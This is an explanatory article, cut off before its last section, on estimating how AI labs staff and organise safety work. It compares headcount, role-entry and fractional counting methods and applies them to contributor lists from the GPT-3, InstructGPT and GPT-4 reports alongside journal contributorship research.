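# Inferring how AI labs organise safety work from contributor lists and public records

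## What outsiders can see of an AI lab's organisation

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American and British examples. These labs publish much more about their models than about their own organisation. They rarely release organisation charts, so an outsider usually can't look up how many people at a lab work on safety, which teams they are in or whom they report to. Researchers and journalists rely instead on public sources such as contributor lists in technical reports, job postings, interviews with people who have recently quit and prospectuses for share sales. Hardly any of these sources were created to show who does safety work, so using them well requires knowing what each kind covers.

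People want to know how AI labs organise safety work because the labs have made promises about it. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments about severe risks, leading AI companies pledged to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to this work. Model providers can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the code similarly requires providers to make clear who is responsible for managing risks and to give those people appropriate resources. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the resources covered by the code as people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

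"Sufficient" and "appropriate" don't specify a number, so critics tend to look at headcount. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and estimated that they make up about 3.4% of the staff of four labs. That share is a reasonable starting point, but it can change for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, it falls if a lab hires five hundred salespeople and keeps the same number of safety researchers.

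### Four kinds of work

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. Engineers repeatedly adjust a very large neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this stage in one sentence and lists the sources of the text as public data, such as internet pages, and licensed data. Staff design the network, gather and clean the text, and keep thousands of chips running together for weeks. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it.

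Post-training turns that model into a usable assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the lab trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that post-training can improve a model's reasoning and can also stop it from going along with malicious requests. Someone on a post-training team might therefore work on mathematics one week and refusals the next.

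Deployment safety covers the risks of models in use. Its staff decide what a model should refuse, write usage policies, watch for misuse, and red-team their own model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Some of this work is described in system cards, documents published with models on their safety tests and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card, for example, covered disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity among other risks, and described adversarial testing with experts in the relevant fields.

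Alignment researchers study how to make models, including ones that don't exist yet, pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of this research isn't tied to a particular product. Some researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave to study how the fault arises and whether further training removes it. Others do mechanistic interpretability, which means working out which calculations inside a network produce a given behaviour, or look for ways people could check the work of systems more capable than they are.

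On paper these are four separate jobs, but one person can easily do several of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists Jamie Kiros as lead for deployment research and evaluations. Kiros and Hyeonwoo Noh, the lead for pretraining research, also appear under architecture research, the design of the network. A reader could therefore justify either including Kiros in a count of safety staff or leaving Kiros out.

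Even a single task can count as either safety work or product development. The GPT-4 report presents RLHF simply as the way OpenAI fine-tuned its model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, lists RLHF as an example of "immediate product safety" in the company survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). An engineer who works on RLHF could therefore be counted as a product developer or a safety worker. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, had a similar problem sorting a lab's uses of computing power into those that make models more capable and those that don't. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and chose to err on the side of calling work "capabilities". Anyone who counts safety staff has to make a similar choice, which affects the total.

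### Size and authority

All of this evidence bears on two questions. The first is how many people, how much money or how much computing power goes to safety work. The second is whether safety staff have the authority to change, delay or stop the training or release of a model.

Headcount can make a lab look more serious about safety than another lab whose safety staff have more power over launches. Suppose one lab has 200 safety staff, who test every new model and send a memo to the head of product, who decides whether to launch. A second lab has only 12, but it can't release a model until their manager signs off. A week before launch, both labs find that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The first lab's head of product notes the finding and launches on schedule, while the second lab delays its launch until the problem is fixed.

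A safety team's size matters as well as its authority. Twelve people may be too few to find the problem, and a veto is of little use to a team that has no time to run the tests. But outsiders can estimate size much more easily than authority, because they can count names and vacancies. To judge authority, they need to know the rules and, better still, what happened when somebody tried to use them.

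Several labs publish a safety framework, a document that states which test results require which safeguards and who decides. The Future of Life Institute found the part about who decides inadequate at two of the leading labs, a problem that a headcount would not reveal. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks and advises on safeguards. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

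### The kinds of record

| Record | Who produces it | Purpose | What it counts or describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor list | The lab, often through one of the people on the list | To give credit for a model | Credit |
| System card | The lab | To report on a model's safety at release | Tests and safeguards, sometimes credit |
| Job posting | The lab's managers and recruiters | To fill a post | Vacancies |
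| Press report or organisation chart | Journalists | To inform paying readers | People and reporting lines, as far as sources know them |
| Staff account | Current or former employees | To explain a departure, to warn, to defend the lab | One person's experience |
| Company disclosure | The lab | To inform or persuade the public, or to meet a duty | Whatever the lab has chosen or has to measure, such as computing power |
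| Securities filing | The company and its lawyers | To sell shares lawfully | Legal powers, finances and business risks |

Contributor lists look the most like staff lists, which makes them easy to misread. The GPT-4V credits are alphabetical and were compiled by Raul Puri, the project's research engineering lead. A list like this is meant to acknowledge people's work on one model. Someone who worked on it for two weeks can have the same entry as someone who worked on it for a year, while an alignment researcher who spent that year on an unrelated experiment may not be listed. System cards are even less informative about staffing because they mostly document the results of safety work, and thirty pages of biological risk testing could come from a large department or from three people and a contractor.

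Job postings are public and frequently updated. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined them for signs of strategy and were careful about what they could not infer. A team with 20 open roles might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten, or none. Postings are evidence of what a lab wants to become, but the change in vacancies from one year to the next does not measure the change in staff.

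Journalists can get closer to the structure itself, but their accounts depend on who talks to them. The Information, a technology news site, offers organisation charts among its data tools. Fortune (2024) reported the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that people there who focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo's remark is directly about authority, which a list of names doesn't show. He also told Fortune that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and that his sense of the chief executive and president "consolidating power" was an impression. People who leave unhappy probably talk to reporters more readily than people who stay, so a series of such interviews may make a lab look worse than it is. These interviews are most useful when several people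 independently describe the same event.

Only the company itself knows the numbers, and it usually chooses which ones to release. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's own assessment of how well it is meeting its charter. In September 2026 the company went further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gave figures on how it divides its computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company's reason was that computing power shows where a developer is putting its effort and is among the easier inputs to verify.

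Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Olson's 3.4% is a share of people, not computing power, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether Anthropic does better than average. Anthropic cautioned, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent its whole safety effort. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants labs to report such figures regularly and have outside auditors check them.

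Securities filings are the most formal of these records. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe itself to investors and can be liable if it misleads them on something important, so its lawyers have a reason for care that they lack with a blog post. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out on its opening pages who will choose the company's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. These powers matter for authority in the long run, but they don't show whether a safety researcher with a worrying test result can delay a release.

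### Role entries, people and full-time equivalents

The most common counting mistake is to confuse units. A role entry is one appearance of one name under one heading of a contributor list, so one person can have several. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the labour of one person working full time, so two half-time people make one. Statisticians have long counted people and labour separately. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring research, defines headcount and FTE as separate quantities.

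Take an invented model with four contributors, all of them full-time employees, and three headings in its credits.

- Ruth appears under pretraining, post-training and deployment safety, and gave a tenth of her time to safety.
- Paul appears under post-training and deployment safety, and gave safety four tenths of his.
- Inge appears only under deployment safety and did nothing else.
- Tom appears only under pretraining.

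The credits contain seven role entries for four people. Three of the seven entries (43%) are for safety, and three of the four people (75%) have a safety entry. Measured by labour, safety received 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.5 of the 4 FTE, or 38%. If each person counts only towards their main job, only Inge counts towards safety, which gives 25%. All four percentages are correct. The first two can be calculated from the credits alone, but the third requires knowing how people spent their time, which a list of names and headings doesn't record.

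A contributor list can have far more entries than people. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023) counted 815 entries for 284 people in the GPT-4 report's credits, an average of 2.87 each.

Asking the labs directly has produced few staffing figures so far. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on each safety research team, counting each person once, under their primary team. This prevents double counting but leaves out the work people do for other teams. Five companies returned the survey. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave figures. The only number came from the Chinese lab Z.ai, which put its Safety Center at "10+" and described the centre's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks,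 which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

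## Before 2023: contribution statements in science and in early OpenAI papers

Scientific journals faced the problem of uninformative author lists long before AI labs did. A list of eight authors doesn't show who had the idea, who ran the experiment and who only lent the equipment. Journals therefore introduced contribution statements, which are short notes on what each author did. Researchers have since analysed these statements in large numbers and occasionally checked them against other evidence. Their findings help in reading the credits of AI papers, which look much the same.

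### How journals came to ask who did what

Biomedical journals introduced contribution statements in the late 1990s, when author lists were growing and editors worried about guest authors, who are listed despite contributing little, and ghost authors, who do much of the work but aren't listed. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found guest authors on 18–19% of sampled biomedical articles and ghost authors on 8–11%.

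For more than a decade, each journal used its own categories of contribution, according to *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021). The open-access PLOS journals had five: conceiving and designing the experiments, performing them, analysing the data, contributing materials or tools, and writing the paper. Researchers and publishing staff then developed a common scheme, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), in workshops starting around 2012. It became an American national standard in 2022.

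NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) defines 14 roles. Two are for planning (conceptualization and methodology), six are for carrying out the research (investigation, software, formal analysis, validation, data curation and visualization), and two are for writing (original draft, and review and editing). The other four are supervision, project administration, resources and funding acquisition. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. According to Dublin Core, a journal can also ask whether each person's part was lead, equal or supporting, but this is optional.

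None of the 14 roles is specific to safety. Someone who tried to get a model to explain how to make a weapon would probably be listed under investigation or validation, along with the people who tested its arithmetic.

Authors fill in these statements themselves. At PLOS, the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, was responsible for their accuracy (Patterson and Cohen, 2007, *“Simple Rules for Editors”?*). *PLoS Medicine*, one of its journals, also emailed every author for confirmation and made no final decision until all had replied. When a lab publishes its own model report, there is no outside editor to ask contributors for this confirmation.

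### What the statements measure

Larivière and colleagues studied 87,002 PLOS articles and found a division between conceptual and technical work. Authors who performed experiments had published their first paper an average of 6.8 years earlier, compared with 13.2 years for those who conceived and designed experiments. This roughly fits how laboratories usually work, which is some evidence that people don't fill in the contribution forms at random.

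In the physics papers, about a quarter of authors had credit for all five tasks, compared with a tenth or less in biomedical research. Larivière and colleagues thought this had more to do with the field's generous authorship customs than with physicists sharing the work more equally, since everyone who takes part in a high-energy physics experiment signs the paper. Companies' customs may differ too. If one lab credits everybody who came to the safety meetings and another credits only the people who ran the tests, the first will seem to have more safety staff.

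The choice of categories also affects the results. *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) compared PLOS statements from before and after the switch to CRediT and found noticeable differences. If a lab renames the headings in its contributor lists between two models, the lists could show a similar change even if nobody changed jobs.

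Contribution statements are better evidence of what kind of work people did than of how much they did. Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared statements with author order on more than 12,000 articles and surveyed about 6,000 corresponding authors. According to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*, the statements and author order often didn't match. The statements contained little information about how much a contribution had mattered to the project. They also contained little about effort, which was a particular problem when several people shared a task. Only a minority of the scientists found the statements more useful than author order.

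CRediT hasn't solved this problem. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, used the CRediT statements of 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers to see whether AI tools had changed how research teams divide their work. They note that the statements record only whether someone had a role, not how much time or effort they put into it. If an AI tool cuts a week of programming to an afternoon, the programmer is still listed under software. They add that the entries may reflect negotiation within the team. In the sample's papers from 2018 and 2019, teams averaged 6.6 members, of whom 4.9 had a writing role. Someone who corrected two paragraphs counts as much towards that figure as the person who drafted the paper.

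Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used contribution statements to infer hierarchy. They looked at which activities the same person tended to do in 89,575 statements from four journals. One cluster contained the verbs conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret and write. They called the people who did these things lead authors and classed everyone else as support. Their measure of hierarchy, the L-ratio, is the number of lead authors divided by the total number of authors. A team of ten with four leads has an L-ratio of 0.4, and they call any team with a ratio below 0.5 "tall", or hierarchical.

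Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the ratio from other information, such as the authors' career ages and citation records, and applied it to 16.4 million papers. On papers with statements, the estimated and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates therefore accounted for about 44% of the variation between teams.

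Researchers still use the measure. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of scientific teams in East Asia, uses the same seven verbs and cut-off. But a low L-ratio only means that a small part of the team did the thinking and writing, and it doesn't show who could give orders. A department head who could have cancelled the project counts as support if their only credit is for commenting on a draft.

### A check against what authors typed

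A better test of who did what would use traces that authors leave unintentionally. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, found such traces in LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with mathematicians and physicists. LaTeX users define their own shortcuts, called macros, and reuse them across papers. Pei and colleagues collected the source files of 1.6 million papers and recorded which macros each author had used before. If one of an author's macros appeared in a joint paper, they took this as a sign that the author had helped write it. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, 8 macros matched Huber's record and 40 matched Lindner's, so the method attributes a sixth of the writing to Huber and five sixths to Lindner.

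They compared the results with 469 self-reported contributions. Of the authors whom the method identified as writers, 87% also had a writing credit in the published statement (a precision of 0.87), and the method found 71% of the authors who had such a credit (a recall of 0.71). The two records mostly agree, but both are imperfect, so their agreement doesn't prove either of them right. A precision of 0.87 is also less impressive in fields where nearly everyone gets a writing credit. In the PLOS data, about 80% of physics and mathematics authors had one, so picking authors at random from those papers would give a precision of about 0.80.

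The second check used Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that logs changes. Pei and colleagues counted each author's edits by hand, ranked the authors, and compared this ranking with the one from the macros. The Spearman correlation was 0.6, which is moderate agreement on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). This result comes from 14 author records in only two papers. A later version of the study, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025), reports a different statistic for this check, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with a p-value of 0.07. If macros and edits were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

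The researchers compared macros with statements and macros with edits, but they didn't compare statements with edits, so even a strong result would have supported the statements only indirectly.

### Lists of hundreds

Most of this evidence comes from small teams. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed the CRediT roles on 137,120 papers, which had about seven authors each on average. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors from a separate analysis of scientists' publishing histories, partly because individual contributions to such papers are hard to interpret, but didn't apply that limit to the role data. Bianchini and Coroama excluded papers with more than 100 contributors from their role data because such large collaborations may not resemble ordinary teams.

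OpenAI's GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, which is above the first limit, and the GPT-4 credits list 284 people, which is above both. The studies of journal papers therefore can't show how well lists this long work.

My guess would be that long lists are better evidence about some things and worse about others.

 

*Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (2019) found that each author tends to do fewer tasks as teams grow. One heading may therefore describe most of what a person did on a very large project. But the lack of any record of time spent matters more when 60 people share a heading than when three do.

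### GPT-3: tasks without teams

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, and ends with an unusually detailed contribution statement. Its 26 short entries list names and tasks in ordinary words instead of using CRediT. The tasks range from writing fast code for the chips to designing and leading the research, which Dario Amodei did. Six people have an entry related to ethics or misuse.

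| Person | Task related to ethics or misuse | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhini Agarwal | Analysis of fairness and representation | Writing the paper |
| Girish Sastry | Human evaluations of the model | Test software, writing the paper |
| Amanda Askell | Human evaluations of the model | Writing the paper |
| Ariel Herbert-Voss | Analysis of threats from malicious use | None |
| Gretchen Krueger | Editing and red-teaming the paper's policy sections | None |
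| Jack Clark | Leading the analysis of ethical impacts and advising the other five | Writing the paper |

If each task counts as a heading, the statement contains 63 role entries, six of which (10%) are in the table's middle column. Six of the 31 people (19%) have such an entry. A stricter reader might leave out the human evaluations, since asking people to judge a model's output is also an ordinary way to measure its quality. That would leave four people (13%). A keyword search could wrongly count Krueger, who red-teamed part of the paper, not the model.

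Ten of the 31 authors wrote the paper, and nobody else has a task with one of the seven lead verbs, so the L-ratio is 0.32 and the team counts as "tall". Four of the six people in the table are lead authors, compared with six of the other 25. This is probably because members of the ethics group wrote up their own analyses, rather than because the group outranked the engineers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, isn't a lead author by this measure, because his entry is for early advocacy and advice.

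The statement doesn't mention a safety or alignment team, although the authors were willing to name teams and thanked the infrastructure and supercomputing teams in the acknowledgements. A reader in 2020 could infer that at least six people had studied the model's social effects and that Clark led the analysis, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had a separate group for alignment research or whether any of the six could have delayed the model's release.

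### InstructGPT: a team without tasks

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with RLHF. The paper's title page lists 20 authors, with stars marking nine as primary authors. A footnote calls the work "a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team" and identifies Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike as the team leads, but the title page doesn't show who did which tasks.

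The list on this page records who had worked on the project, so neither nine nor 20 is a reliable figure for the team's size in 2022. The footnote doesn't establish that every author belonged to the team, and the list would omit any members who were busy with other research. Two of the 20 had already left OpenAI by the time of publication, Askell for Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

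The InstructGPT paper also cites work on learning from human feedback that a reader of the GPT-3 credits would have missed. Ouyang and colleagues based their method partly on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and seven co-authors. Five of the eight are also authors of the GPT-3 paper: Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford and Amodei. The GPT-3 acknowledgements thank two more, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, for early discussions about scaling. None of the seven is credited there for learning from human feedback, because the GPT-3 paper wasn't about that. Someone who sorted staff by their GPT-3 tasks would have classed Ziegler and Wu as engineers who built large models, but Wu was later a primary author on InstructGPT, the alignment team's project.

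Counting only authors leaves out the contractors who did much of the labour behind InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, thanked them by name in the acknowledgements, and said the work would have been impossible without them. The list of contractors has 40 entries but only 39 different names, because one appears twice.

The project also improved the product. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This work would count as alignment if sorted by team name and as post-training if sorted by task. OpenAI's customers were already using early versions of InstructGPT, so the alignment team clearly had some influence on what the company offered them. The credits don't show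 whether the team could have stopped the company from offering them a model.

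## March 2023: the GPT-4 report credits people by area of work

The GPT-3 paper listed tasks, and the InstructGPT paper named a team. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* combines the two approaches. Its credits have seven headings, six of which sound like departments, and dozens of subheadings for particular jobs. The credits were about the closest OpenAI had come to publishing an organisation chart, and people soon began to read them as one.

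### The layout of the credits

Six of the seven main headings start with a group of "core contributors", most of whom have a title such as "Throughput lead" or "Usage policy lead". Subheadings with plain lists of names follow. The seventh heading, additional contributions, has no core contributors. It first lists six senior people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, without describing their roles, and then covers communications, legal work, security and similar jobs.

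| Main heading | Subheadings | Role entries | Distinct people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 125 | 68 |
| Long context (handling longer texts) | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Vision | 8 | 67 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 8 | 181 | 71 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 18 | 255 | 128 |
| Deployment | 10 | 89 | 68 |
| Additional contributions | 9 | 86 | 84 |
| Whole list | 61 | 815 | 279 |

The people in the last column add up to 465, because many of them appear under more than one main heading.

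According to a footnote, all the author lists are alphabetical, so a name's position doesn't indicate seniority or effort. OpenAI also asks readers to cite the report under the company's name, so there is no first author. A few names are out of order. Among the internal testers, Daniel Kokotajlo appears between Jeremiah Currier and David Dohan and again with the other Ks, and Shyamal Anadkat also appears twice. Somebody probably merged several lists by hand, at least one of them sorted by first name. David Farhi, who also managed the optimization team, is the only person credited with "authorship & credit attribution".

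### Safety work appears under four headings

None of the main headings is called safety. Six subheadings have "safety" or "refusals" in their names, and they come under three different main headings:

- Reinforcement learning and alignment has model safety (26 names) and refusals (14).
- Evaluation and analysis has safety and policy evaluations (24).
- Deployment has trust and safety engineering (3), trust and safety monitoring and response (9), and trust and safety policy (4).

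These six are a reasonable narrow definition of safety work, and together they have 80 role entries. Half are in reinforcement learning and alignment, and only a fifth are in deployment.

A broader definition would add nine more subheadings. One is "alignment data" under vision, which lists only Long Ouyang. Another is "foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work", which lists 14 people. The other seven are in evaluation: acceleration forecasting (how a release might speed up AI development), economic impact, overreliance, privacy, non-proliferation and national security, the internal adversarial testers, and the system card. The total would then be 214 entries, including 62 for the testers and 42 for the system card.

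Some safety work may not be visible under either definition. Sandhini Agarwal, Todor Markov and Lilian Weng all have safety entries and also appear under pretraining data. The subheading there is just "Data", so readers can't tell whether they were removing dangerous material from the training text, which most people would call safety work, or doing something else, such as finding more textbooks.

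### Why 815 is not a headcount

Tony Hou made the Learning-AI count of 815 entries and 284 names and published it four days after the report came out. The 815 are role entries, not people, though Hou called them "head counts".

Even 284 slightly overstates the number of people. The credits give Rai Pokorny's name in three forms, and they list both Dan and Daniel Mossing, both Sam and Samuel Wolrich, and a "Janko" who is presumably Janko Altenschmidt. Merging these variants leaves 279 people. The public listing for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* also has 279 authors besides OpenAI, though OpenAI corrected some names after Hou's count. The credits contain 817 entries as printed, or 815 if Kokotajlo and Anadkat count once each as testers.

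People have about 2.9 entries on average, with a median of two. 97 people (35%) have only one, while 16 have eight or more and account for 139 entries, or 17% of the total. Hou noticed that 11 of those 16 had also contributed to "additional non-tech areas". All 11 are listed there for the blog post and the paper, so they were mostly writing up their own work.

The number of entries also depends on how finely OpenAI divided the work. Of the 14 people under refusals, 13 also appear under model safety. If OpenAI had merged these two subheadings, narrow safety would have 67 entries instead of 80, and its share of all entries would fall from 9.8% to 8.4%, with no change in the people or their work.

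### Fractional counting

In a count of entries, someone with ten entries counts ten times as much as someone with one. Fractional counting instead gives each person a total weight of one. Each of a person's *k* entries counts as 1/*k*, so someone with *s* safety entries adds *s*/*k* to the safety total. Dividing that total by the number of people gives the safety share.

Take five people from the list, using the narrow definition:

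| Person | Role entries | Safety entries | Fractional safety weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevor Cai | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Jan Leike | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Florencia Leoni Aleman | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Raul Puri | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Andrea Vallone | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Total | 29 | 7 | 2.03 |

Of Puri's ten entries, six are under vision, two are for evaluating the model's capabilities and vision, one is for the infrastructure that runs the model for users, and one is for safety and policy evaluations. Leoni Aleman's only entry is for trust and safety monitoring. Four of the five people (80%) have at least one safety entry, but only seven of the 29 entries (24%) are for safety. Fractional counting, which counts each person by the share of their entries that are for safety, gives 2.03 out of five people, or 41%.

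The same three methods give these results for the whole list:

| Method | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Role entries | 80 of 815 (9.8%) | 214 of 815 (26.3%) |
| Distinct people with a safety entry | 50 of 279 (17.9%) | 101 of 279 (36.2%) |
| Fractional counting | 18.1 of 279 (6.5%) | 64.6 of 279 (23.1%) |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest. Using the same list, a critic could say that 6.5% of the GPT-4 effort went to safety, and OpenAI could say that more than a third of its contributors worked on safety.

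The choice of definition changes the shares more than the counting method does, mostly because the broad definition includes the internal testers. Without their subheading, the broad shares drop to 18.7% of entries, 26.2% of people and 13.4% by fractional counting. Twelve people are listed only as internal testers. The report doesn't give the time they spent, which could have been an afternoon or several months.

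Fractional counting gives a low figure under the narrow definition because people with safety entries also tend to have many other entries. The 50 people in the narrow group average 5.2 entries each, compared with 2.4 for everyone else, and fewer than a third of their entries are for safety. Only two of them, Leoni Aleman and Rosie Campbell, have no other entries.

Fractional counting does not measure labour, although it sounds more like a measure of labour than the other two methods do. It assumes that people split their time equally between their entries, which nobody has shown. It also gives odd results for the leads. Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang were co-leads for refusals and model safety, and Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao were co-leads for safety evaluations. Together, the four have 12 narrow safety entries, which add 1.4 to the total, while Campbell and Leoni Aleman have one each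 and together add 2.0.

Both definitions leave out the core contributors' titles, although some, such as "Trust & safety lead", are clearly about safety. Including these titles would raise the shares based on entries and on fractional counting, but not the number of people, because everyone with such a title is already among the 50.

If I had to quote one of these figures, I would quote the number of people with a narrow safety entry and describe it in those words.

 

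Fifty of the 279 people credited in the GPT-4 report had at least one entry for safety or refusals. They may have spent the rest of their time on other work, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI had 50 safety staff. Later estimates of that number draw on other evidence.

### The overlap with reinforcement learning

Twenty-seven people appear under model safety or refusals. Nineteen of them (70%) have another entry under reinforcement learning and alignment, such as building datasets, running the main training runs or designing the format for chat messages. The nineteen include Barret Zoph, the overall training lead, and John Schulman, who led the whole area.

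This overlap is unsurprising given how OpenAI taught GPT-4 to refuse. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, staff wrote a rubric for judging answers to risky requests. A copy of GPT-4 then used the rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, or an answer with forbidden content. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The people working on refusals therefore needed prompts, a reward signal and a training run, just like the people making the model more helpful.

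OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed company policy 29% more often when answering sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. These safety improvements came from the same training process that made the product pleasant to use.

The overlap is much smaller for deployment. Fifteen people appear under its three trust and safety subheadings, and only one of them, Vallone, also has an entry under reinforcement learning and alignment. Writing usage policy and watching for misuse seem to have been more separate from training, at least in the credits. Most of the 15 did contribute to testing the model or writing the system card.

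### Alignment and post-training

The GPT-4 report lists Leike and Ryan Lowe, the two alignment co-leads, as core contributors under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", alongside the leads for code, infrastructure and the reward model. This heading and the abstract's reference to a "post-training alignment process" suggest, but do not establish, that alignment was part of post-training at OpenAI.

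The list supports this conclusion for work on GPT-4 itself. Every title and subheading that mentions alignment or RLHF is in this area, except Ouyang's entry under vision. Leike's six entries are typical. He is listed as co-lead and under datasets, model safety, refusals, foundational RLHF work, and the blog post and paper.

The list doesn't support the stronger claim that the alignment team reported to the head of post-training. A year earlier, the InstructGPT paper had named an Alignment team led by the same two people. That team could have kept its own managers and research programme while lending people to GPT-4, or it could have merged with the reinforcement learning team. The credits would look much the same in either case, because they record who helped with the model but omit reporting lines.

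The headings can easily mislead, as OpenAI's later credits show. Later in 2023, it published a separate list for the image-reading GPT-4V. That list has a main heading for safety contributions, with leads for policy research, red teaming and safety systems research. It also has a research subheading called "Deployment, alignment & post-training research", so alignment is still listed with post-training, but now also with deployment.

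The GPT-4 credits in March have no main heading for safety, while the GPT-4V credits a few months later have one with 19 people. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had created a new department, because 13 of the 19 already had a narrow safety entry in the GPT-4 credits, scattered across several areas. OpenAI may have reorganised in the meantime, or Puri, who assembled the GPT-4V credits, may have preferred a different layout. The 19 are 16% of the 119 people on the GPT-4V list, close to the 17.9% for GPT-4 under the narrow definition.

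Even in the GPT-4V credits, the safety heading doesn't contain everything. Trust and safety engineering is under deployment, and alignment data is under research.

### Evaluation and the number of people

Hou concluded from the count that GPT-4 was "heavily invested in evaluation and results analysis". At first glance, this is the best supported of the popular readings. Evaluation and analysis comes first by every method, with 255 entries, 128 people and a fractional total of 75.6. Deployment has the next highest fractional total, at 51.2.

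Without the internal testers, evaluation still has the most people (103) and the most entries (193), but its fractional total falls to 48.5, behind deployment. Whether evaluation took the most labour therefore depends on how much time the testers spent on it.

Most of these people weren't full-time evaluators. Only 32 of the 128 are listed under evaluation alone. The others include engineers who checked the model's coding after helping to train it to code, and security staff who looked for unexpected abilities. Evaluation also has 18 subheadings, more than twice as many as pretraining or reinforcement learning, so people had more chances to be listed there.

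Evaluation also includes work that isn't specific to safety. Twenty-one people measured the model's capabilities, eleven tested its coding and eight looked for contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data. A lab that cared only about selling a better product would need all three. It is fair to conclude from the credits that OpenAI put more people into evaluation than into pretraining, but not that it put more people into safety than into pretraining.

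### Leads and managers

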